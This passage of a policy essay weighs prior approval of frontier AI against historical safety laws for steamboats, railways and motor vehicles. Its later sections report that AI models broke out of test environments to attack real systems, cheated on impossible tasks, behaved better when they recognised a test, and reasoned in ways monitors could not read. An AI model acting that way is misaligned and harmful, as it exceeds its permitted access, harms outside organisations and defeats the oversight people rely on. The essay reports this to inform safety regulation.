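Illinois also requires audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep a client could face the same temptation to be lenient as the steamboat inspectors of 1838. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Their earlier discussion draft partly addresses the auditors' conflict of interest. It would make large developers hire a verifier within a year and then every six months, but the federal government would license and oversee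 the verifiers. A verifier that approved everything could presumably lose its licence, a risk that the inspectors of 1838 hardly faced.

The EU AI Act reaches further than any of the state laws. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market and, from August 2026, can fine its developer. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Act mostly regulates after the fact, though its duties begin before release.

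### Federal limits on particular models

In March 2026, the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws. Since California already had a frontier AI law in force, this would partly be deregulation in the strict sense of removing existing rules.

The administration's practice soon became less consistent. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then talked about releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order President Trump issued in June only lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. Five leading developers have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, but neither the order nor these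 agreements let the government block a release.

On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that this forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The practice seems to have continued. In August, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), said the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

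If that is right, American developers needed prior approval in practice, but there was no published test for granting it. The British Board of Trade had less discretion over railways in 1842, because it could postpone an opening only on grounds set out in the law and had to show the company its inspector's reasons. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, objects that the government acted against AI models under powers poorly suited to them, with "no due process for the affected company", and wants Congress to legislate.

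The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework in which Congress would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model but would not let it block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could proceed. Britain's railway law of 1840 similarly allowed inspectors to examine new lines but not to stop them from opening, a power Parliament added in 1842.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in mid-2026 that the industry set up a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Hassabis's proposal would amount to prior approval if members had to pass the body's tests before each release. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress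 and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body would have no such laws or supervision unless Congress acted first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is the clearest case of prior approval among the recent proposals, and it would apply at an earlier stage than the railway version because the government could intervene before a model is finished. Amodei still opposes a general pause in AI development.

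### Whether to wait for proof of harm

People on every side of this debate cite earlier technologies. Frazier divides the "try first" approach into three stages. First a technology spreads with few barriers, then governments respond to proven harms, and finally Congress turns the rules that worked into national law. Frazier cites the 1893 law on railroad brakes and couplers as a success at the last stage because Congress aimed it at one well-documented problem.

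That is a fair reading of the 1893 Act, but the documentation came from accident statistics that the federal government collected, not from leaving the railroads alone. The government had likewise paid for the experiments on steamboat boilers. Waiting for evidence works only if somebody is gathering it, so Frazier's history is a good argument for early incident reporting, which the three state laws require.

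Frazier mainly criticizes a different group of laws, which cover AI companions (chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship). Connecticut's legislature considered a bill to keep minors away from companions that put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy or safety. Frazier objects that the bill had no expiry date and that the evidence of harm is thin. Frazier likens such laws to "targeting engineers rather than boilers", as Congress supposedly did in 1838.

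The comparison fails because the 1838 Act did target boilers, though its inspections were weak. Frazier also contrasts chatbots, whose effects are uncertain, with boilers, whose role in explosions people could clearly identify. Elsewhere, however, Frazier quotes a writer on the steamboat era who found that "nothing was clear-cut". Congress in 1838 had to act on disputed evidence, much as state legislators do now.

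Utah uses the approach Frazier prefers. An AI company there can negotiate exemptions from state laws, lower penalties or time to fix violations in exchange for sharing information with the state. One participant, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions while the state evaluates its safety procedures and results. This looks like a good way to learn about a narrow product. It is also closer to prior approval than "try first" suggests, because a company that needs an exemption must agree on terms with the government before it can operate.

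Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the government will need years to build the capacity to govern very powerful AI, so it must start before such systems exist. Frazier also wants governments to invest early in their ability to measure harm, but he would mostly hold back binding rules until that investment produced evidence. The history of steamboat regulation shows a drawback of waiting, since 14 years passed between the first federal law and one that worked.

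In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), the economist John Cochrane argues that nobody has correctly predicted the social and political effects of a major technology, so governments should not regulate AI on the basis of such predictions. This seems mostly right for social effects. A reviewer looking at Facebook in 2004 could hardly have foreseen its role in Myanmar. The argument is less convincing for physical dangers, since a British committee recommended boiler tests in 1817, two decades before Congress acted. How far it applies to AI therefore depends on the type of harm.

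### Early laws with bad designs

Lindsey also cites steamboat regulation, but to criticise SB 1047's design. Lindsey argues that the 1838 Act failed because Congress left the standards vague and nobody supervised the inspectors, and that SB 1047 would have repeated the mistake by leaving important technical details to a state agency and a new board.

A second comparison is with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The Act made manufacturers label ingredients truthfully, but they could still sell drugs that did not work. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not even cover false claims about cures. Lindsey thinks SB 1047 made a similar error by covering models based on what went into them instead of what they could do. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used about 3 per cent of the bill's computing threshold, but on one test of ability it beat frontier models that were only a few months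 older.

The cost threshold would also have become less effective over time. Lindsey cites a projection that the price of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. The bill covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, and it did not let officials lower the cost threshold. As training became cheaper, increasingly powerful models would have escaped the law. These are strong criticisms, and part of the problem remains because the state laws that passed define frontier models by 10^26 operations.

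Lindsey's third case is the Red Flag Acts, Britain's restrictions on early road vehicles. By the 1860s steam traction engines weighing up to 14 tons were using narrow roads built for horses. An Act of 1861 limited them to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. The Locomotive Act of 1865 was much stricter:

- At least three people had to work each vehicle.
- One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.
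- The speed limit fell to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns.
- Anyone who broke these rules could face a fine of up to £10.

The Act covered every road vehicle that did not use animal power, so the light motor cars that inventors developed in the 1880s fell under the same rules as traction engines. In 1896, Parliament exempted light vehicles from the worst restrictions and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

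Critics have long claimed that the Acts cost Britain its lead in the car industry. Lindsey repeats the claim and writes of a three-decade delay, but adds in a footnote that proving it is beyond the scope of the note. Petrol cars appeared only in about 1886, so the law held them back for roughly ten years, not thirty. Parliament had also dropped the compulsory flag in 1878, although somebody still had to walk ahead of the vehicle. By 1913 British companies were making more cars than German ones, but fewer than French ones. The Acts probably slowed British motoring for a while, and they may have discouraged inventors from developing lighter steam vehicles before 1886, but lasting damage to the industry is much harder to show.

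The Red Flag Acts are also an odd warning against regulating before harm appears. Members of Parliament discussed fatal accidents in 1865, so they were responding to existing harm, as Frazier recommends. The Acts regulated how vehicles were used and did not require an official to approve a vehicle before its owner could drive it. They went wrong because Parliament wrote specific numbers into law and did not revise them when vehicles changed.

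The steamboat laws suggest that legislators should be specific, but the Red Flag Acts were extremely specific and became badly outdated, which is a problem for Lindsey's overall argument. Lindsey proposes an expert national agency that can update the details, and the 1871 steamboat law gives that some support. Another answer is for the law to state what a safety measure must achieve but not how, as Congress did for couplers in 1893. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this second approach. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for having verifiers judge whether a company's framework is adequate instead of writing technical standards into law. The word "adequate" may be the Act's weak point, since Congress had to replace the similarly vague "sufficient" in its rule on train brakes.

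### Regulating a machine or its effects

In his Brookings paper, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler contrasts regulating the effects of railroads with regulating their tracks and switches. He adds that governments regulated access to the telegraph instead of its wires. He concludes that AI rules should address particular effects, such as monopoly and lost jobs, and that many agencies will have to share the work because AI affects almost everything.

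The coupler law contradicts this account of railroad history, because Congress protected workers by changing the machine that was crushing them.

A weaker version of the argument does hold up. Legislators can start from a technology's effects and still end up writing rules about the technology. In 1893, Congress started with deaths among brakemen and traced them to particular equipment, rather than trying to regulate railroads in general. Legislators worried about biological weapons could likewise start with the danger that a model will help an amateur build one, and find that the practical remedy is to test models for that ability.

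Writing before ChatGPT, Wheeler dismissed the most serious dangers because human-like AI was "not progressing with the feared apocalyptic pace". Progress since then has made that judgement outdated. This matters to the argument because governments can often observe and correct job losses and monopoly over several years, but they can't do the same with a catastrophe.

### The early internet as a debt

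Ramzanali and Lenhart think American technology policy has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws over new industries. This resembles the technical debt that software engineers take on when they use shortcuts to finish a program on time, which makes each later change harder until somebody fixes the underlying code. AI companies train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on cloud services, and reach users through search engines and app stores. Congress never wrote suitable rules for those markets, so in their view a law that covers only a few frontier developers will leave much of the problem unsolved. They want a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data.

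The restrictions of June 2026 are good evidence for advocates of a new AI agency, because the government wanted to control a frontier model and had nothing better than export law to do it with. Their account of the internet is less complete. Missing laws were only part of the problem, since Section 230 removed existing liability and Facebook was already under an FTC order before the Cambridge Analytica affair. A new agency would have to enforce its rules better than the FTC enforced that order.

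The programmer who coined the term "technical debt" thought that some debt was reasonable, because a working product today can be worth a messier program tomorrow. By the same logic, regulating the internet lightly in 1997 could have been sensible even if doing so for 30 years was not. Thierer and others at R Street, who credit the policy with building a leading industry, could accept that it was sensible in 1997.

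### Which government should make the rules

Other historical arguments concern pre-emption. Lehrer and de Quesada Covey want local power on the Grange model, mainly over matters such as data centres, which use a town's land, water and electricity. They write that local governments "should never try to regulate an AI model", because it operates on a global network.

The Grange example does not support state frontier AI laws, at least as they use it. They accept that the farmers' state laws did not work and that federal rules had to follow. This fits their view of AI models but gives less support to their argument about local power.

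Thierer's testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* attacked state regulation more broadly. He warned that with more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, a patchwork of rules would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" in the competition with China. The mismatched railroad couplers that state laws produced offer some support for his warning.

But a developer can follow the strictest state law everywhere, whereas a railroad car can't easily have two kinds of coupler. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours will usually also satisfy California's 15-day rule. New York's legislators also deliberately aligned their law with California's. Thierer's concern is more serious for the many other AI bills, on subjects ranging from hiring to therapy, than for the frontier laws.

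The obvious compromise is for Congress to replace state laws with a similar federal one. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft would pre-empt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, and would put similar duties into federal law. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a broad ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that the United States has only ever settled authority over an important new technology gradually, with Congress pre-empting fairly narrow groups of state laws as problems appeared. Railroad regulation fits that pattern, since states set up commissions decades before Congress passed federal laws.

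### Why opposing camps cite the same events

Several of these authors draw opposite lessons from the same events:

| Event | Used to support stronger rules | Used to oppose early or broad rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboat explosions before 1852 | Lindsey: a vague law without supervision let people die | Frazier: travel grew enormously, and the first law had the wrong target |
| Railroads before 1893 | Branch: the lack of early guardrails multiplied harm | Frazier: waiting led to a narrow law that worked |
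| Federal control of railroad rates | Lehrer and de Quesada Covey: it addressed real problems | Frazier: it went beyond the evidence and led to capture |
| The internet in the 1990s | Ramzanali and Lenhart: it left a debt | Thierer: freedom from advance permission helped it grow |

Frazier and Lindsey mostly agree on the facts, but one of their disagreements is about what counts as success. Frazier measures it by how far a technology spread and what people gained. The price of shipping 100 pounds of goods upriver from New Orleans to Louisville fell from $5 in 1815 to 25 cents in 1860. Lindsey measures success by whether a law prevented the harm it targeted. The steamboat era went very well by Frazier's standard, but badly until 1852 by Lindsey's. The question for policy is whether Americans could have had the cheap transport with fewer deaths.

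Steamboats probably would have spread even with a yearly pressure test. After the Supreme Court broke up a steamboat monopoly in 1824, the number of boats in New York City rose from 6 to 43 in a year, and the fare to Albany fell from about $7 to less than $5. Frazier concedes that the new boats were often worse built and that their captains raced each other. The inspection fees of 1852 came to $35 a year at most, and Frazier reports that one company made $4,000 from a single voyage in 1817, though competition had cut profits by the 1850s and replacing a weak boiler cost far more than the fee.

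Another disagreement is over which deaths to count. Frazier also counts the people who might have died if stricter rules had kept travellers off steamboats, and cites Chicago's 1916 rate of 16.9 deaths for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles. Such deaths should count in principle, but that figure comes from a crowded city decades later and measures deaths per vehicle. Comparing the risk to travellers would require deaths per mile on the stagecoaches and river craft they would have used instead. Frazier makes a similar point about AI, listing uses such as reading the brain scans of stroke patients. If a rule delays such a tool, people may die whose deaths would not appear in accident reports.

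According to CSIS, American frontier bills define a catastrophe by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and the state laws require a single incident to cause the harm. The explosion of the *Moselle* would have met this definition. The Revere collision, with 29 deaths, would not, and nor would the coupling accidents that killed 433 railroad workers in 1893, because the workers died in separate accidents. A safety framework written only to meet such a definition could ignore a danger that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents. Obernolte and Trahan's draft leaves out the words "single incident", which might close that gap. It would also require companies to report some dangerous failures that hurt nobody, as British railways had to do if the Board of Trade asked.

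The arguments also depend on different guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Lindsey, in warning about the Red Flag Acts, assumes that British carmakers would have kept up with their rivals under looser rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart assume that earlier laws would have prevented much of the surveillance and market concentration they describe. Some guesses of this kind have better evidence than others. Researchers could compare steamboat explosions after 1852 with the earlier trend, and they could count the apps that disappeared under Europe's privacy law. There is no comparable measure of the harms a general privacy law would have prevented or caused on the American internet, so confidence on either side is harder to justify.

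### The fear of regulatory capture

The most common objection to giving the government more power over AI is that the largest developers will end up using that power. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Lindsey's history of the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 shows how this can happen. The largest meatpackers first opposed federal inspection, then supported it once an exposé had destroyed public trust in their products and Congress had agreed that taxpayers would pay for the inspections. Smaller companies found compliance harder to afford.

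AI companies try to influence the law. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in a year, compared with $26 million for Meta and $16.5 million for Google, though not all of that spending concerned AI. It adds that company briefings fill gaps in Congress members' technical knowledge. The laws that passed are those companies could most easily accept. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 writes into law what major developers already claimed to be doing, and CSIS finds that the stricter bills failed.

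This could be capture, or it could be legislators starting with measures they knew were workable, as Congress did in 1893 when it required couplers that some railroads already used. One way to tell is whether a law makes it harder for new companies to compete. The main duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up is largely exempt. That is nearly the reverse of the meatpacking case. A requirement to pass expensive tests before release would be more worrying if it applied to companies of every size.

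Companies can also capture the decision not to regulate. Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies lobbied for the Red Flag Acts, which restrained their competitors. In the current debate, though, the head of the company that spent the most on lobbying in Transformer's figures reportedly told the president that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Informal restrictions on particular models are also risky, because a company with good access to the White House can negotiate in private and its competitors may never learn the terms.

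Supporters of a regulator mostly answer that good design can limit the problem. Lenhart and Ramzanali list the problem among the open questions in their *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026 Research Agenda*. Lindsey points to nuclear power, where inspectors have offices at the plants but report to government administrators elsewhere, and to the FDA's outside advisers, who must follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Such people are harder to find for AI because much of the expertise is inside a few companies. Judges had the same trouble finding steamboat inspectors in 1838, and Congress only partly solved it by putting inspectors on government salaries.

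## Where the comparisons hold for frontier AI and where they break

The table compares frontier AI with four of the earlier cases on six features that affected how well safety rules worked.

| | Steamboat boilers | British railway lines | Couplers and brakes | Social media | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can officials count the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1889 | Partly | Small failures, yes; catastrophes, no |
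| Is there a known remedy? | Mostly, by 1836 | Yes for track and signals, no for wind | Yes, by about 1888 | For some harms | Partial ones |
| Can an inspector test for the danger? | Yes, with water pressure | Mostly | Yes, on the spot | For some features | Tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety |
| How fast does the product change? | Over years | Slowly, through wear and repairs | Over decades | Constantly | Almost weekly |
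| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, boat by boat | Yes, by closing the line | Yes, car by car | Yes, feature by feature | Yes, unless the developer has published the weights |
| Where does the danger begin? | When the crew raises steam | For passengers, at opening | When the car enters service | When many people join | In training and testing |

The rows on counting, testing and where danger begins matter most for prior approval, because a reviewer has to know what to look for, how to find it and when to look. The rows on change and recall matter for how long an approval remains useful.

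### Learning from accidents

Coupling accidents usually killed railroad workers one at a time, and the trains kept running. Railroads could test a new coupler by fitting it to some of their cars and counting the injuries. Steamboat explosions killed more people at once, but they were frequent enough that the effects of the 1852 law were visible within a year.

Most AI failures are also small and frequent, such as inventing a legal citation or deleting the wrong file. Developers can learn from them much as railroads learned from accidents that crushed workers' hands. But the frontier AI laws mainly address catastrophes, which nobody can study in large numbers.

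Suppose AI would cause a disaster of a certain size about once every 20 years, and a new law halves the risk. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster rises from 61 per cent to 78 per cent. A government that saw no disaster in those ten years would learn very little about whether its law had worked, because that outcome was likely either way.

The first disaster might also be much larger. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help could spread around the world, while even the *Sultana* explosion was confined to one boat.

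Near misses can partly replace disasters as evidence about risk. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, their developer, Anthropic, simulated the worst case and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. This gave Anthropic the kind of measurement railroads could make, without any deaths. But such tests help only with dangers that resemble the near miss, just as engineers learned nothing from coupling accidents about wind on the Tay Bridge.

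### What a clean test record can show

Testing before release is meant to find dangers before they cause accidents, but it reveals little about very rare failures unless testers run an enormous number of tests. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this is below 5 per cent whenever p is more than about 3/n. So after n tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

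| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives the worst case that fits the tests, and the true number could be zero. But if a single failure could kill thousands of people, even 3 million tests without a failure would not be very reassuring.

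Railway safety was equally hard to demonstrate by trial alone. In 1858 about one British railway journey in 5.3 million killed a passenger who was not at fault. To demonstrate that level of safety, the Board of Trade would have needed about 16 million journeys without a death.

Railway inspectors understood most of what made a line dangerous. At Ballynahinch, for example, Captain Tyler could see that the rails were loose. Boiler inspectors had an even better shortcut, because one severe test covers all the milder ones. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure will almost certainly hold its working pressure the next day.

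AI testers also use severe tests. They try much harder than an ordinary user would to make a model misbehave, and this finds problems that random sampling would miss. But they can't rank every request on a single scale like pressure. A model may refuse a hundred clever requests for help with a weapon and then comply with a simpler one. Testers also can't rely on understanding how the model works. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and arguably do not even mostly understand them.

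The 2026 break-ins show how misleading a modest number of tests can be. In July, Anthropic reported finding three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who did 1,000 similar runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in, and would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. The runs with break-ins each took at least about 10 hours, so 70,000 runs of that length would take about 80 years of computing, though a company can do many at once.

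Even these figures depend on treating the runs as independent, which they weren't entirely, since four of the six came from the same exercise and attacked the same target.

The rate also depended heavily on the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos 5 a different exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is about 5,000 times the rate in the larger set, which included other models and many other tasks. The rule of three can therefore put an upper limit on the failure rate only for uses that resemble the tests.

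### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a boiler, a language model may behave differently when it is being inspected, because it responds to text and the text of a test often contains clues that the situation is artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

AISI published findings on 2 December 2026. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose in a few months from almost nothing to nearly the American level. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the models that recognised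 tests, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A model can consider whether it is in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to distinguish these thoughts from actual changes in behaviour for Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had apparently shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

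In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

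The model cheated about a fifth as often when the test was announced, so an inspector who announced it would have underestimated how much the model otherwise cheated. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. The announcement may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well, which would be less worrying than a model that hides its faults from inspectors.

Evaluation awareness makes good results less reliable than bad ones. A model that behaves well in a test may be doing so because it has recognised the test, but a model's claim that it knew the test wasn't real is a weak excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations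 where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Regulators have faced a similar problem before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, usually by having another model review their actions and written reasoning.

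AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't see steps the model doesn't write down.

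### No agreed pass mark

Even a perfect test needs a standard for passing. The steamboat law of 1852 set a maximum working pressure, and any inspector could check a boiler against that number. Frontier AI has no comparable standard that developers and governments both accept.

Developers have also written their own standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two levels of danger for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while one at the higher level could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at the lower level "with some uncertainty". After the 2026 incidents, it also raised its rating for the risk of catastrophe caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". These judgements may be sensible,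 but Anthropic wrote the scale for its own models, and another examiner could reasonably reach different judgements from the same evidence.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain frontier training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which are organised, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

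Without a standard, an examiner under pressure from a developer can pass almost anything, as the inspectors of 1838 often did. The examiner can also refuse almost anything out of dislike for a developer, who will find it hard to prove the decision wrong.

### Danger before release

Building a railway line could kill workers, but the line endangered no passengers until it opened, so Parliament had good reason to make its safety check at the opening. By contrast, the AI incidents of 2026 happened before the products were released.

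In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. While looking for a hidden piece of data, they attacked real systems, in some cases explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

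OpenAI had a similar failure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls the institute's own incident one of several across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests for some weeks while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

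A review before release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents, because they happened during the testing that such a review depends on. Testing was also dangerous for the Franklin Institute, though less so, which is why it blew up its boilers in a quarry. The later water tests let a weak boiler fail safely, and AI testers need an equally safe way for a model to fail. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

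It isn't clear that a reviewer would have spotted the underlying fault either. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. AISI had an exercise that was impossible to solve, also by accident, and the model cheated so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. An official test might have covered such cases, but only if its designers had thought of them.

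A release review also misses use by the developer's own staff. Developers give new models to their employees, who use them to write code and do research, sometimes with access to the company's most sensitive systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that for known kinds of misaligned behaviour, and those that appear only in some situations, use inside the company is more likely to lead to catastrophe than customers' use. If that is right, a release review comes after the more dangerous stage. It would also never apply to a model that the developer kept for itself.

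Companies have started to set controls at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a sequence in which the company isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them while staff use them, and protects against misuse once the public has access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. This is closer to Parliament's arrangement for the Forth Bridge, which had an inspector at the works throughout construction, than to a single visit before opening. But OpenAI invited these assessors and could presumably end the arrangement.

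Checking models at release still makes sense for some dangers. An outsider who wants help with a biological weapon can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless someone steals the model. The railway comparison holds fairly well for that danger.

### Copies, updates and foreign models

A railway carries people and goods between fixed places, so an inspector knows roughly what it will do after it opens. A frontier model, by contrast, can attempt almost any task that a person can do with a computer, including fraud and cyberattacks. Ball says an astonishingly broad range of problems could arise from a technology as general as "intelligence itself". A reviewer can check the most dangerous uses but can't list every possible use.

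A fault in an AI model appears in every copy at once, so it can cause harm more widely than a weak bridge, which endangers only the people who cross it. Ball argues that because AI systems are software and can run in unlimited numbers, harmful activity could grow fast enough to overwhelm society's defences.

But copying also spreads repairs. American railroads took years to fit new couplers and brakes to all their cars, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for every customer in a day.

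Published weights can't be recalled, and anyone who has them can often remove the model's safeguards with little computing power. The case for review before release is therefore stronger for open models than for hosted ones, because a regulator that blocks publication can prevent a mistake that nobody could later correct. Ball nonetheless thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the extra risk, but warned that this could change as models improved.

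A national regulator also can't approve every model that its citizens use. A foreign railway company had to build its line on British soil to carry British passengers, so it had to deal with the Board of Trade. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published model weights that anyone can download. A government could ban companies from using an unapproved foreign model, but it would struggle to stop a determined criminal from using one.

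A refusal also becomes less effective over time. Ball estimated that any expensive ability would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If so, an American refusal would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. A delay can still help, because people could use the time to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak.

Ball also objects more fundamentally to rules modelled on product safety, arguing that "the model" is the wrong thing to regulate. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, and future ones may learn continuously. An examiner who approved a model in March might find a noticeably different one in June. Reviewing every update would be unworkable, but exempting small updates would let them add up without review, as happened with social media feeds. Safeguards matter to a regulator too, since Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 but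 has stronger protection against misuse.

Ball would regulate the companies instead, including their internal models, research practices and security. The government would license and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Regulating the company solves the problem of weekly updates and covers staff use. The exchange Ball proposes resembles the conditional protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 more than it resembles Section 230, which required almost nothing in return. But developers could choose among competing certifiers, much as steamboat owners could choose among inspectors. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which would have to be strong because developers could also decline certification.

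### Drugs, aircraft and the small number of developers

Supporters of prior approval can answer that regulators have never needed certainty. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a particular serious reaction, regulators can conclude only that the reaction probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. The FDA approves drugs on trials of about this size and watches for rarer problems afterwards. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks. American regulators also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people, before governments grounded it.

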